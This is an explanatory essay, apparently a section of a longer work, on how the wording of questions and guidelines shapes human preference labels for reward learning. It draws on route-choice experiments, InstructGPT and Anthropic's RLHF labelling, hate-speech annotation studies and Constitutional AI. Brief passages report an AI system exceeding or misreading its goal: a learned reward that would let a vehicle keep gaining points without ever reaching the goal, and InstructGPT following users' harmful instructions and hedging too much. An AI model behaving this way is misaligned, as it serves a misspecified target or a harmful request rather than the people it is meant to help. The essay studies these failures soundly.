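Suppose raters choose by regret and pick route B 98% of the time. The algorithm assumes they choose by partial return and has to estimate the value of a move, a coin and the goal. Both routes contain three moves and neither reaches the goal, so only the coins can explain the choice. If a coin is worth *c*, the probability of choosing A is *logistic(2c)*. To make this 0.02, the algorithm has to set *c* to about −2, treating a coin as a loss of two points although every rater knew it was a gain of one. Labels for other pairs could correct this estimate, but more labels for this pair would keep it near −2.

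A mismatch is not always this harmful. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes how a flexible enough reward function can learn the optimal advantage, which is then mistaken for reward. An action's optimal advantage is its value minus the value of the best available action, so the best action always has the highest advantage. A vehicle that treats advantage as reward can therefore still drive well.

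Early instructions for this kind of labelling suited partial return. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), contractors compared 1.5-second clips of simulated robots. They had to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and judge only events they saw. A guide also defined what counted as good for each robot. For a hopping robot, the main criterion was moving to the right, and the height of its centre broke ties. A rater who marked down a robot because it seemed likely to fall after the clip ended would have broken these instructions.

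People who receive no such instruction may well look ahead. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall. One clip ends just before the crash, and another shows a car escaping with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but the researchers expect most people to prefer the second. In a grid game like the one above, they found that regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. They also suspected that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, depending on their training or on how they are asked, and the later experiments tested this.

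### Three questions about the same routes

In the experiment on question wording, three groups of nine people had the same teaching and compared the same pairs of routes. Each person judged 50 pairs, and both routes in a pair began at the same square. The groups differed only in the question:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

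The researchers used the plain "prefer" question as a control. They intended "immediate outcomes" to elicit answers based on partial return and "decision-making" to elicit answers based on regret.

Only the shift towards partial return was statistically significant. Partial return predicted 54.8% of choices under the "prefer" question and 65.2% when people judged immediate outcomes. Regret predicted 69.9% of choices under the "prefer" question and 68.7% under the "decision-making" question. The regret model gave people's actual choices a slightly higher probability under the "decision-making" question, but that difference was not significant either.

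Each group had only nine people, and the significance tests treat each pair of routes as a separate observation, even though answers from one person tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between one person's answers were only 0.05, about 48 of them would carry roughly as much information as 14 independent answers. The margin of error for the difference between two groups would then be about 12 percentage points, more than the shift of 10.4. Matching the pairs across groups makes the comparison more precise, which this rough calculation ignores. Still, a replication with more people would be worthwhile before anyone relies on the size of the shift.

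The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 participants because they had misunderstood the game or paid too little attention. Strict exclusions make sense here because the answer key applies only to people who know the points. But the effect may be smaller, or different, in a labelling project that cannot discard half of its raters.

### Better rewards from different questions

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether the wording mattered for training by splitting each group's labels into training sets of several sizes and learning a reward function from each set. They calculated how a vehicle would drive if it followed each learned reward function, and scored that driving with the true reward function. They counted any score above 0.9 as near-optimal, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1.

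Both reworded questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the "prefer" question did when the algorithm assumed the preference model that the question was meant to elicit. The improvement for "immediate outcomes" fits the change in labels, but the improvement for "decision-making" is harder to explain because the labels had barely moved towards regret. Small changes in a few informative pairs could have caused it, but so could chance. The researchers judged this result from graphs, without a significance test, and all the training sets for a question came from the same nine people.

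### Training people and showing them numbers

Two other interventions did more than reword a question. In one experiment, 124 people answered "Which shows better behavior?" Some saw each route's score, others saw its regret, labeled "opportunity cost", and a control group saw no numbers. Nobody was told to use the numbers.

In another experiment, with ten people per group, participants learned to calculate either the "score so far" (partial return) or the "biggest possible final score". For routes with the same start, choosing the one with the higher possible final score is the same as choosing the one with lower regret. Participants practised with feedback, and the final question included the name of the quantity they had learned. In a further version, participants learned the quantity in the delivery game but rated routes in a space game with different points.

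The table gives the percentage of choices that matched each prediction. Each "after" column is for the group that the researchers steered towards that prediction.

| What the researchers changed | Partial return, control | Partial return, after | Regret, control | Regret, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
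| Training, then a different game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question only | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers and training people both had larger effects than the question alone, except that training on regret did not carry over to a different game. The researchers suspect fatigue, because people in that group found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned partial return. Displaying the numbers is impractical in ordinary projects, since calculating them requires the reward function that the project is trying to learn.

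The groups steered towards partial return generally moved towards that preference model in particular, which suggests that they were applying a different standard to the same points. If the interventions had only taught people the game better, one group's answers should have fitted both preference models best.

Labels that follow the intended standard can still produce poor rewards. People trained on partial return gave labels that matched the model much better, but the rewards learned from those labels led to worse driving than the control group's. This is probably because adding a constant to the reward for every move doesn't change the difference in partial return between two routes of the same length. If each move in the earlier example earned one point instead of costing one, routes A and B would have partial returns of 5 and 3. The difference would still be 2, so raters would make the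 same choices, but the vehicle could now keep gaining points by never reaching the goal.

Pairs in which one route reaches the goal early can reveal the difference, because the two routes have different numbers of moves. When the researchers added 50 such pairs with calculated labels, the learned rewards improved. So the problem lay at least partly in the choice of routes, and rewording the question would not have supplied the missing comparisons.

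### What "prefer" asks for

The word "prefer" doesn't name a standard, but in all four control groups in the table, regret predicted more of people's choices than partial return did. This was true even though the teaching in the question and training experiments had displayed the score so far, which should have encouraged people to think about partial return.

One explanation is that people supplied their own standard, based on what they knew about the task. They had learned that the vehicle's aim was to earn as many points as possible, which meant reaching the goal. That aim gives a person comparing routes A and B a reason to prefer B. When raters judge helpfulness, a project usually cannot calculate which standard they supplied.

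The comparison doesn't prove that people were calculating regret. Two short routes may earn the same number of points, in which case partial return predicts no preference and can't match the choice. People may also have used a simpler rule that often gives the same answer as regret, such as preferring the route that ends closer to the goal.

It would nevertheless explain why asking about "better decision-making" changed so little. If people already understood "prefer" as a question about good driving, the two wordings would mean nearly the same thing to them. The researchers similarly note that the control answers left less room for a shift towards regret. With nine people per group, though, the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that the wordings are equivalent.

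"Prefer" and "immediate outcomes" are easier to tell apart. Someone who knows the points can prefer route B and still say that A has better immediate outcomes, because A earned two more points. Her values would stay the same, but the right answer to the new question is A, so the change in her answer would be specification. In the "forbid" experiments, by contrast, the verb seemed only to move the threshold for saying yes.

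People only partly followed the new target. When they judged immediate outcomes, about a third of their choices still did not match partial return, and their answers were still affected by how much closer a route brought the vehicle to success. Some of them may have counted the vehicle's final position as an outcome, since it is good to end up two moves from the goal.

The researchers wrote the candidate questions themselves and voted on which to use. One they rejected was "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?" This seems a clearer way to ask about partial return, because it excludes any reward the vehicle might get later. The researchers did not test it in the experiment, so nobody knows whether raters would have followed it more closely.

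### A question that moved answers towards another target

Raters' understanding of the questions differed more from the intended meaning in a follow-up with random events. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels to the map. A vehicle that enters one comes out of another at random, which may leave it closer to the goal or further away.

Once chance matters, a good decision can have a bad result. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a poor decision, even if the ticket wins. Regret measures the decision by its average result, so it ignores luck. The researchers therefore added another measure, the change in expected return, which counts where the vehicle actually ended up:

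*change in expected return = partial return + V(end) − V(start)*.

Without chance, this is regret with the sign reversed. Chance can make the two differ, as in this invented example. A vehicle is five moves from the goal, so *V(start)* is 45. It can move one step towards the goal or use one move to enter a one-way tunnel. The tunnel is equally likely to put it one move from the goal, where it can still earn 49 points, or 21 moves away, where it can earn 29. These average 39, so after subtracting one point for the move, entering the tunnel is worth 38 points on average, seven fewer than driving straight to the goal.

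Entering the tunnel therefore has a regret of 7 wherever the vehicle comes out. But if the rater sees it come out next to the goal, the change in expected return is −1 + 49 − 45 = 3. A step towards the goal scores zero on both measures. A rater who judges decisions should choose the step almost every time, while the model based on the change in expected return gives a probability of *logistic(3)*, or about 0.95, that the rater chooses the lucky tunnel over the step.

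Three new groups of ten people compared routes on such a map. The control group again answered "Which path do you prefer?", the second group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and the third answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers meant the third question to focus people on the points earned and the vehicle's final position, which the change in expected return also takes into account.

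Neither reworded question produced a significant shift towards its intended model. "Prefer to start with" did produce a significant shift, but towards regret. Under "better decision-making", 61.2% of choices matched regret, compared with 65.9% in the control group, but this difference was not significant.

Raters may have understood "prefer to start with" differently from the researchers. The researchers saw the route as the start of a longer trip, so its end point mattered. But a rater could easily take the question to mean "Which route would you choose at the start?" Nobody knows at that point where the tunnel leads, so the sensible answer depends on the average result, which is close to what regret measures. The wording would then have specified a target, but not the one the researchers intended.

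Other explanations are possible. The question may merely have made people think harder about reaching the goal. Regret and the change in expected return agree on any pair of routes without tunnels, so this could have moved people's answers towards both. The result could also be a fluke, since it was one unexpected result among several comparisons, with ten people per group. The researchers could have learned more by asking participants to explain the question in their own words.

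The learned rewards do not show which explanation is right. Labels from "prefer to start with" led to near-optimal driving more often than the control labels did when the algorithm assumed that labels reflect the change in expected return. Labels from "better decision-making" led to an improvement with larger training sets, but not consistently with smaller ones. Someone who looked only at how well the vehicle drove could conclude that "prefer to start with" had worked as intended.

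### Is it a bias to fit the question to the algorithm?

It seems odd to change people's answers to suit an algorithm. Developers often use partial return because it makes learning simpler, which raters have no reason to care about. If people naturally prefer route B, a question that makes them choose A may seem to put the developer's convenience ahead of their judgement.

The worked example suggests a reply. Suppose that raters judge immediate outcomes and choose A 88% of the time, and that the algorithm assumes partial return. It can fit their choices by giving a coin its correct value of 1. If other comparisons establish the points lost per move and the value of the goal, it can also calculate that driving straight to the goal earns 45 points and collecting the coins first earns 41. The vehicle will then take route B. The raters' choice of A helped produce the driving they preferred because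 the algorithm used that choice to estimate point values rather than to select a route directly.

On this view, a label is evidence about people's values, and the algorithm has to interpret it according to the question raters were asked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues likewise want to change how people express their values in choices without changing the values. In their experiment, they could rely on the values staying the same because they had taught everyone how the game was scored. Outside a game, people may have no settled values for a question to bring out. Ghafouri and colleagues point to decades of research in which people constructed preferences on the spot from cues in the context. If a question about immediate outcomes makes raters care more about those outcomes, it has changed their values as well as specified what to measure.

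The objection is also right when a project wants to know what people prefer. Someone deciding which route to offer passengers would make a specification error by asking which has better immediate outcomes and reporting the result as a preference. The training experiment shows that such a report could mislead. People who had learned to choose the higher score so far mostly did so, but when asked how often they agreed with that standard, their average answer was 4.2 on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The average was 6.3 among those who had learned the standard based on regret.

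Showing people numbers is a more questionable method than changing the question. In that experiment, everyone judged which route showed "better behavior", but some saw only the score. Good behaviour in this game is not the same as a high score after three moves, and nobody told participants to equate the two. If the display led them to do so, that looks more like framing bias than specification, even though it made their answers easier for an algorithm to use. Asking about the score openly would be preferable, since raters and later users of the data could see what was asked.

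The researchers suggest collecting a separate set of labels for each question, because each set can contain information that the other lacks. For example, partial return shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while regret shows that buying the ticket was a poor decision. An algorithm could learn from both sets if each label were marked with the question the annotator was asked. Without that information, pooling the labels would make the two kinds of answer look like disagreement.

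Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say the distinction matters less for most current preference data from language models, because raters usually compare single answers instead of parts of a longer process. They expect it to matter more as models carry out longer tasks. A chatbot that has only asked a patient two questions about her symptoms has achieved little, but asking first may have been the better decision. A rater who sees only those turns needs to know whether to judge the outcome so far or the decision.

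## Comparing language model answers: whose judgement the instructions ask for

In the route experiments, the researchers had set the points, so they could calculate the correct answer to each question. Chatbot answers have no preset points, so someone has to decide what makes one answer better than another. That could be the developer who writes the guideline, the rater who reads it, or the public that the rater is supposed to represent. Two RLHF papers from 2022 document different choices, but they are not a guide to what either company asks of its raters today.

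### OpenAI's detailed instructions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that was better at doing what users asked. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers. To choose them, the researchers labelled some prompts and answers themselves, then checked how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. They also graded the candidates' own answers to sensitive prompts and asked which topics and cultural groups the candidates felt able to judge. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, using soft cutoffs of 75% agreement with their own labels and a grade of 6 out of 7.

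The successful candidates received training, detailed written instructions, and access to a chat room where the researchers answered their questions. The researchers revised the instructions as they went, partly because they came to better understand what they wanted to measure. For example, they stopped asking whether an output was "potentially harmful", since raters had to speculate about how someone might use it, and asked instead about specific features, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. Each new question was narrower than the old one, so fewer "yes" answers would not have shown that the outputs had become safer.

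The paper states whose preferences the labels were meant to express: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". It also lists other influences, including the raters and the customers whose prompts they worked on. Raters had to infer what the person who wrote each prompt wanted, and the paper acknowledges that they could guess wrong.

The raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so there is no sign that the screening raised agreement. Most comparisons had a label from only one person, so the training data contained little record of disagreement.

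### Anthropic's undefined terms

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They wanted to test their training methods rather than prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, so they mostly let raters interpret these words for themselves. Raters chatted with a model and chose between two possible replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they chose the more helpful and honest reply. In a separate task, called red teaming, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

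Most of the raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Bai and colleagues looked at the most prolific ones, about 20 people who had produced roughly 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, on the guess that people who wrote well would also judge well. They didn't select raters by their labels, and only later checked about 320 comparisons against their own judgement. They agreed with the raters about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They call this agreement poor, but suspect that the sample was unrepresentative, because their trained model did worse on it than on the full test set.

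OpenAI's 72.6% measures agreement between raters, so it is not directly comparable with the 63%. The closest OpenAI figure is the 75% cutoff for agreement with researchers, but that applied to a screening test. Low agreement with the researchers is a fault only if the raters were supposed to judge as the researchers would.

| | OpenAI (InstructGPT) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the key words | Defined in detailed instructions | Mostly left to raters |
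| How researchers chose raters | Agreement with the researchers and skill with sensitive content | Quality and variety of their conversations |
| Reported agreement | 72.6% between training raters, 77.3% between unscreened raters | About 63% between researchers and raters |
| Conflicts between criteria | An order of priority in the instructions | Separate labels for helpfulness and harm |

Anthropic did give its raters some guidance. The researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful", although they did not expect much fact-checking, and raters often preferred replies with links that did not work. In a message to selected raters, the researchers also suggested asking for important information and treating factual errors as harmful. A rater who had thought of harm as insults or dangerous advice would now be judging something different. She would have a reason to call the long answer about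 antibiotics the more harmful one, because it is wrong about how long colds last, though she could still call it the more helpful one in the other task.

A preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) trained mainly on one kind of label, helpfulness or harmlessness, did much worse than chance at predicting the other. Random labelling errors would only have brought its accuracy down towards chance, so the two criteria must often favour opposite replies, as when someone asks for help with robbing a bank and one reply gives a detailed plan. Because raters wrote different prompts for the two tasks, the result doesn't show how often changing the question would reverse the label for the same pair of replies. Models trained on both kinds of label learned to predict both.

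### Helpfulness first in training, truth first in evaluation

OpenAI's researchers also changed how raters should resolve conflicts between criteria. They told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation of the models, "since this is what we really care about".

As an exception, the evaluation instructions let raters favour the more helpful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice.

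Suppose a rater finds the long answer about antibiotics more helpful, despite the mistake. Under the training priorities she should choose it, but under the evaluation priorities she should choose the short answer, because it is more truthful and the exception does not cover medical advice. This is specification, because the instructions have changed which quality decides the comparison, while her opinion of both answers and the facts about colds have stayed the same.

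It is harder to say how often the change mattered. In the final evaluation, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, even though its reward model had learned from labels made under instructions that put helpfulness first. This suggests that raters would choose the same output under either order of priority in many cases. But GPT-3 was easy to beat because it often failed to do what the user asked, so the comparison is weak evidence about pairs where the criteria conflict. Having the same raters label such pairs under both sets of instructions would measure the effect of the change directly.

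InstructGPT's behaviour fits the training priorities. Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps its greatest limitation was usually following users' instructions even when this could cause harm. When asked for toxic text, it produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Learning to put the user's request first would lead a model to do this, but so might any training that made it better at following instructions.

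Whether the training labels contained a specification error depends on what the researchers wanted from them. The labels had the wrong target if judged by what the researchers "really" cared about, but the researchers had chosen that target deliberately. Putting harmlessness first would have required deciding which requests a model should refuse, and they expected the answer to vary between applications. They left that problem for later work.

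Instructions can also have unintended effects. The researchers had told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The raters may have followed their instructions correctly, and the model may then have learned to hedge even on questions that have a plain answer.

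### Asking for a personal view or for a policy

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) had already distinguished two kinds of guideline that resemble the two companies' approaches. A descriptive guideline encourages raters to give their own views, so the labels work like a survey. A prescriptive guideline sets out one view for raters to apply. (Balagopalan and colleagues used "descriptive" differently, for labels that record features instead of verdicts on a rule.) A researcher studying what people find hateful needs the descriptive kind, while a company training a model to enforce its content policy needs the prescriptive kind.

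Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts. They chose posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one, half with a majority for "hateful" and half with a majority against. They then randomly divided 60 people in the United Kingdom into three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Every group labelled all the posts.

- The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and learned that the researchers wanted their own opinions.
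- The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" They had detailed guidelines, and the researchers asked them to set aside their personal feelings.
- The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but received only a one-sentence definition, which said that hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group or its members.

The table gives average agreement and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance as Krippendorff's alpha does.

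| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa is calculated as

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*.

If the percentages in the table are the observed agreement in this formula, chance agreement in the descriptive group was about 67%, so 73.9% was only a little better than chance. Chance agreement is this high when most labels are the same, and here it implies that about four in five labels in each group were the same answer. If that answer was the same in all three groups, the overall share of "hateful" labels hardly differed between them, and comparing only those shares would miss most of the detailed guidelines' effect.

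The control group, who were asked about "criteria" and given a short definition, agreed with each other no more than people giving their personal views did, and the posts that divided one group tended to divide the other. The researchers infer that people given little guidance fall back on their own opinions. The difference between the control and prescriptive groups probably comes mostly from the detailed guidelines, but only the prescriptive group was told to ignore personal feelings, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of the guidelines.

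Annotators can agree on labels that are wrong. If a guideline told them to call every post hateful, they would agree perfectly, but the labels would be useless. Low agreement in the descriptive group is not a failure, because its members were asked for their personal opinions. However, some of their disagreement may come from carelessness, and the labels alone don't show how much. Agreement would probably be higher for ordinary posts, because the researchers deliberately chose contested ones.

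Röttger and colleagues advise projects to choose openly between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines. OpenAI's instructions were mostly prescriptive. Anthropic's were closer to descriptive, but its researchers were not trying to survey opinion. They hoped that a large, varied set of labels would be as worthwhile as a smaller set they had checked more carefully.

### Why should developers listen to raters?

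This hope needs a different kind of explanation, because a survey of opinions has no right answer for a crowd to find. Coyne asks why a developer who disagrees with a rater should take notice of her label. He describes three roles that raters can have, and the answer depends on the role.

In the extension role, raters apply the designers' views to cases the designers don't have time to judge themselves. If a rater's label differs from the one the designers would have given, they can overrule her without hesitation.

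A label in the evidence role is a reason to believe something. It may be evidence about a fact, such as how long colds last, or about a community's views, such as whether most people find a joke offensive. Designers would be irrational to ignore good evidence.

In the authority role, raters help decide how the system should behave, and their decision counts because of who they are. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. A single rater has no such authority, but a group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to accept their decisions.

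| Role | Suitable raters | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Someone has misread the designers' wishes |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Someone is mistaken |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | The community may be divided |
| Authority | A random, representative group | The group is divided and needs a fair way to decide |

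The roles also call for different ways of combining labels. Suppose that three raters each have a 60% chance of being right about how long colds last, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least two of them are right is

*0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648*,

so the majority is more reliable than any one of them. More raters would improve it further, unless they all share the same misconception. This is a good reason to follow the majority on a fact. It is no reason to report only the majority's view of an offensive joke, because if 60% of people are offended and 40% are not, the division is what the project set out to measure. With authority, a majority vote may be a fair way to settle the matter, but that has to be argued on grounds of fairness.

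Coyne places InstructGPT in the extension role and Anthropic's project in the evidence role. The OpenAI researchers' statement that they were aligning to their own preferences and their screening test both support his reading of InstructGPT. But they also wanted raters to work out what the user meant. Coyne's framework allows for this, because designers may want raters to track something other than the designers' own opinions. If the researchers wanted whatever the user wanted, the best raters would be people who understood users well, whether or not they agreed with the researchers.

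### When the same rewording is an interference

Suppose a developer sees many raters choosing the long answer about antibiotics and adds a sentence to the guideline: "Any error of medical fact outweighs a kind tone." Many raters then switch to the short answer. The new sentence tells them how to weigh accuracy against tone, so the change in labels counts as specification. Whether the developer was entitled to make that change depends on the raters' role.

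If the raters are applying the developer's judgement, the new sentence is legitimate because it helps them choose as the developer would. Respect for their independence is not a good reason to keep the old wording, since the task did not ask for their own judgement.

Suppose the developer had recruited a representative panel of patients and promised to follow its decision on how a medical chatbot should balance accuracy and kindness. The added sentence would make that decision for the patients. Even if they all read it correctly and applied it carefully, their labels would be consistent but would record the developer's choice. The developer would have interfered with the panel without introducing framing bias.

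When raters provide evidence, the effect of the sentence depends on what the developer wants to learn. It ruins the evidence if the developer wants to know how patients weigh accuracy against kindness, because the labels will mostly reflect the instruction. It makes no difference if the developer only wants to know which answer contains an error. Telling raters how long colds last would be a problem only if the developer wanted to learn whether they could spot the error unaided.

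Even a panel with authority needs someone to write its first question. The developer has to choose the subject, the answers to compare and the method of counting votes, and each choice could favour one result. Coyne replies that organizations often create independent bodies, as governments do with some agencies, and that developers could set up the process and then keep their distance. On this view, explaining the panel's task before it starts is part of setting it up, whereas changing the weights after seeing its votes is much harder to defend. The panel could also approve a new wording itself.

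The raters at OpenAI and Anthropic had no authority in this sense. Neither company selected them to represent the public or promised to follow their decisions, so revising the instructions took no decision away from them. Jury learning, one of Coyne's examples of authority in practice, models each rater separately so that a developer can choose whose labels decide, and in what proportion. This gives minorities a way to be heard, although the developer still decides who is on the jury.

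### Pipelines that mix up the roles

Coyne argues that raters cannot combine some roles. They cannot have authority independent of the designers if the designers remove every rater who disagrees with them. Raters can more easily serve as both an authority and a source of evidence, as a jury does. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because the jury is likely to be right and because its members were chosen at random.

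A project defeats itself when its parts work against each other. A company that wants to know what the community finds offensive, but dismisses raters who disagree with its staff, will end up with the staff's opinion instead. Coyne finds milder cases in both of the 2022 projects. OpenAI otherwise wanted raters to reproduce its judgements, but it asked candidates which groups they could judge sensitive speech for, as though it wanted knowledge that its researchers lacked. Anthropic relied on raters' own judgement but kept in touch with them through a Slack channel, which Coyne says was for discussing hard cases. Bai and colleagues give its purposes as fair pay and reporting problems. The message that told raters to treat factual errors as harmful is better evidence for Coyne's criticism.

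Fragmentation occurs when the instructions leave the role unclear and each rater interprets it differently. OpenAI's evaluation instructions told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne expects a rater to wonder whether this means harmless by company policy, her own standards or community standards, and suggests that such confusion may partly explain low agreement between raters. The control group in the hate speech experiment fits this explanation, since its members were given a short definition and still disagreed as much as people who gave personal opinions.

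However, all 19 of the OpenAI raters who answered a voluntary survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, 11 of them strongly. The instructions also defined each of the three words and gave examples. This is only weak evidence against Coyne's worry, because people can misunderstand an instruction without noticing, as the respondents who miscounted half bathrooms probably did.

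Misattribution occurs when a developer publicly misdescribes the raters' role. If a company says its chatbot reflects the judgement of a representative public, but its staff wrote the definitions and corrected the labels, the company will seem to share responsibility for harmful outputs with people who had little control over them. OpenAI was unusually candid about this when it said it was aligning to its own preferences.

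### One question at a time

Raters rarely have one role for everything. Coyne therefore recommends splitting the labelling task into separate dimensions and choosing raters, instructions and methods of aggregation for each. He gives four examples:

| Question | Recommended role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence about what customers like | There is no correct tone, and the company has a right to its own style |
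| Is the advice on medication dosage correct? | Evidence about facts | There is a correct answer, and the designers don't know it better than suitable raters |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Evidence about a community's views | The answer depends on community standards |
| Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer? | Authority | The public has a stake in how a chatbot handles political controversy |

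The election example is the most debatable. The election had a winner, and a representative panel might vote for the chatbot to withhold a true statement. Coyne accepts that there is a correct answer, but thinks that whether the chatbot should give it is a question of democratic legitimacy. Someone who believes that a chatbot should always answer factual questions truthfully will see the possibility of such a vote as a reason to limit the panel's authority. Coyne says that raters' discretion to settle disputes need not be unlimited, and cites *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl and colleagues, 2025).

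For the answers about antibiotics, doctors could judge whether the statement about four days is correct, patients could say which answer they found reassuring, and the company could choose the tone. Because each group would answer a different question, a disagreement between doctors and patients would no longer look like an error by one of them.

The project would still need a single score for training. If doctors favour the short answer and patients the long one, someone has to decide how much each judgement counts. Coyne admits that his proposal leaves this open. He points out that every project already sets such weights, at least implicitly, and that we can ask whether the designers, the evidence or a representative group should determine the weights, too. Splitting the task doesn't remove the hardest decision, but it makes the decision visible to others. A rater asked only "Which is better?"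 makes the same trade-off without anyone else knowing what it was.

Separate labelling costs more, and at some point further divisions would not be worth the effort. Anthropic used a limited form of it, with separate tasks for helpfulness and harm. Raters had less need to trade one quality against the other, but the researchers then had to decide how to mix the two kinds of data.

### The gaps in every guideline

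All of these schemes face the objection that no guideline covers every case, so raters always have to use some judgement of their own, even when they are supposed to be extending someone else's. Röttger and colleagues concede this about prescriptive guidelines, noting that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation and that Facebook's leaked guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages.

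OpenAI's evaluation instructions were written to convey the researchers' preferences, but in the hardest cases they asked raters for their own. The exception for helpful outputs applied when one output was "much more helpful" and only "slightly less" truthful, and two careful raters could draw those lines in different places. For borderline cases, the instructions told raters to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

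The objection is right that raters in the extension role always use some judgement of their own, but detailed instructions can still be useful. In the hate speech experiment, detailed guidelines removed much of the raters' discretion, though not all of it, and raters who had them agreed far more often than raters with a short definition.

A guideline can also specify whose judgement raters should use in cases its other rules don't cover. Raters could ask the designers, guess what the user would want, estimate what most people would think, or follow their own opinion. OpenAI's instructions used several of these approaches in different places and allowed raters to mark two outputs as tied. If a guideline doesn't specify whose judgement to use, a researcher who treats a rater's choice as an error is applying a rule that the rater never received.

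### When a model applies the principles

Developers can also have a language model compare the answers. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, used human labels for helpfulness when training its initial models. For harmlessness, a model judged outputs by a list of written principles, called a constitution. This shifts the judgement that counts from the raters to the people who write the principles.

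Coyne sees a mixture of roles here. Choosing the principles is extension, because the designers express their own preferences through them. Applying a principle is closer to evidence, because the model relies on what it learned from a vast amount of text about how people use words such as "harmful". In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, the designers leave the choice of principles to a group chosen to represent the public. The model then extends the group's judgement, so a developer who quietly reworded a principle would be interfering with the group's decision, as in the example of the patients' panel.

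Replacing human raters with a model does not close the gaps in the instructions. If a principle does not specify whether a factual error counts as harm, the model will still choose between the two answers about antibiotics. Its choice may reflect common usage, moral arguments in its training text, or some mixture of these, and it cannot ask the designers in a chat room. In the experiment on media bias, changing the definition usually changed models' ratings more than people's, so those who write principles for a model may have more influence over the labels than those who write guidelines for human raters.

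## Criteria that separate specification from framing bias

Someone who rewrites the principles for a model, or the guideline for human raters, may change the target or merely push the labels in one direction. The cases so far called for different kinds of evidence about which had happened. Holleman studied correlations, the Census Bureau's interviewers had official definitions, and the route experiments had an exact formula for each question. Six criteria cover most of this evidence:

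1. Meaning: would competent readers say that the two wordings ask different questions?
2. Prior statement: did the project settle the target before anyone saw the labels?
3. Reflection: when a rater sees both of her answers, does she keep both or notice a conflict?
4. Pattern: do labels change on the items where the definitions diverge, or on all items alike?
5. Use: do the changed labels serve the project's stated purpose?
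6. Standing: may the guideline's author settle the target?

The criteria of meaning, prior statement, reflection and pattern help show whether the target changed. Use and standing help show whether a new target is suitable and whether the author had the right to set it.

### Can two wordings ever have the same target?

The criteria assume that two wordings can share a target, which the physicist Percy Bridgman's view of measurement would rule out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he declared in 1927 that a concept is nothing more than a set of operations, such as the steps for measuring it. On this view, known as operationalism, length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a beam of light are two concepts, and strictly they need two names. Getting the same results wherever both methods can be used is only a practical reason to keep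 one name.

A rating question is also a measuring operation, so if Bridgman was right, questions worded with "forbid" and "not allow" measure different things simply because the words differ. The same would be true of two copies of a guideline with different answers in bold. Every change in labels would then result from specification, and framing bias could not occur.

The philosopher Donald Gillies objected that if a method defines its concept, there is no point in asking whether the method is valid, because it automatically is. Under such a definition, a project that printed one answer in bold could never discover that the bold print had distorted its labels. Carl Hempel, another philosopher of science, warned that defining concepts this way would multiply them endlessly. In labelling, each new typeface would define a new kind of helpfulness, and nothing a project learned from one guideline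 would apply to the next.

Bridgman had a point, though, that scientists should demonstrate that two methods measure the same thing instead of assuming it, and Holleman's correlations are an attempt to do so. He also took apparently trivial details seriously. When he discussed how to measure a moving streetcar, he asked whether it matters if the person with the metre stick jumps on from behind or lets the car pick him up in front, and answered that only experiments could settle it. In 1938 he conceded that his remark equating concepts with operations went too far when taken out of context.

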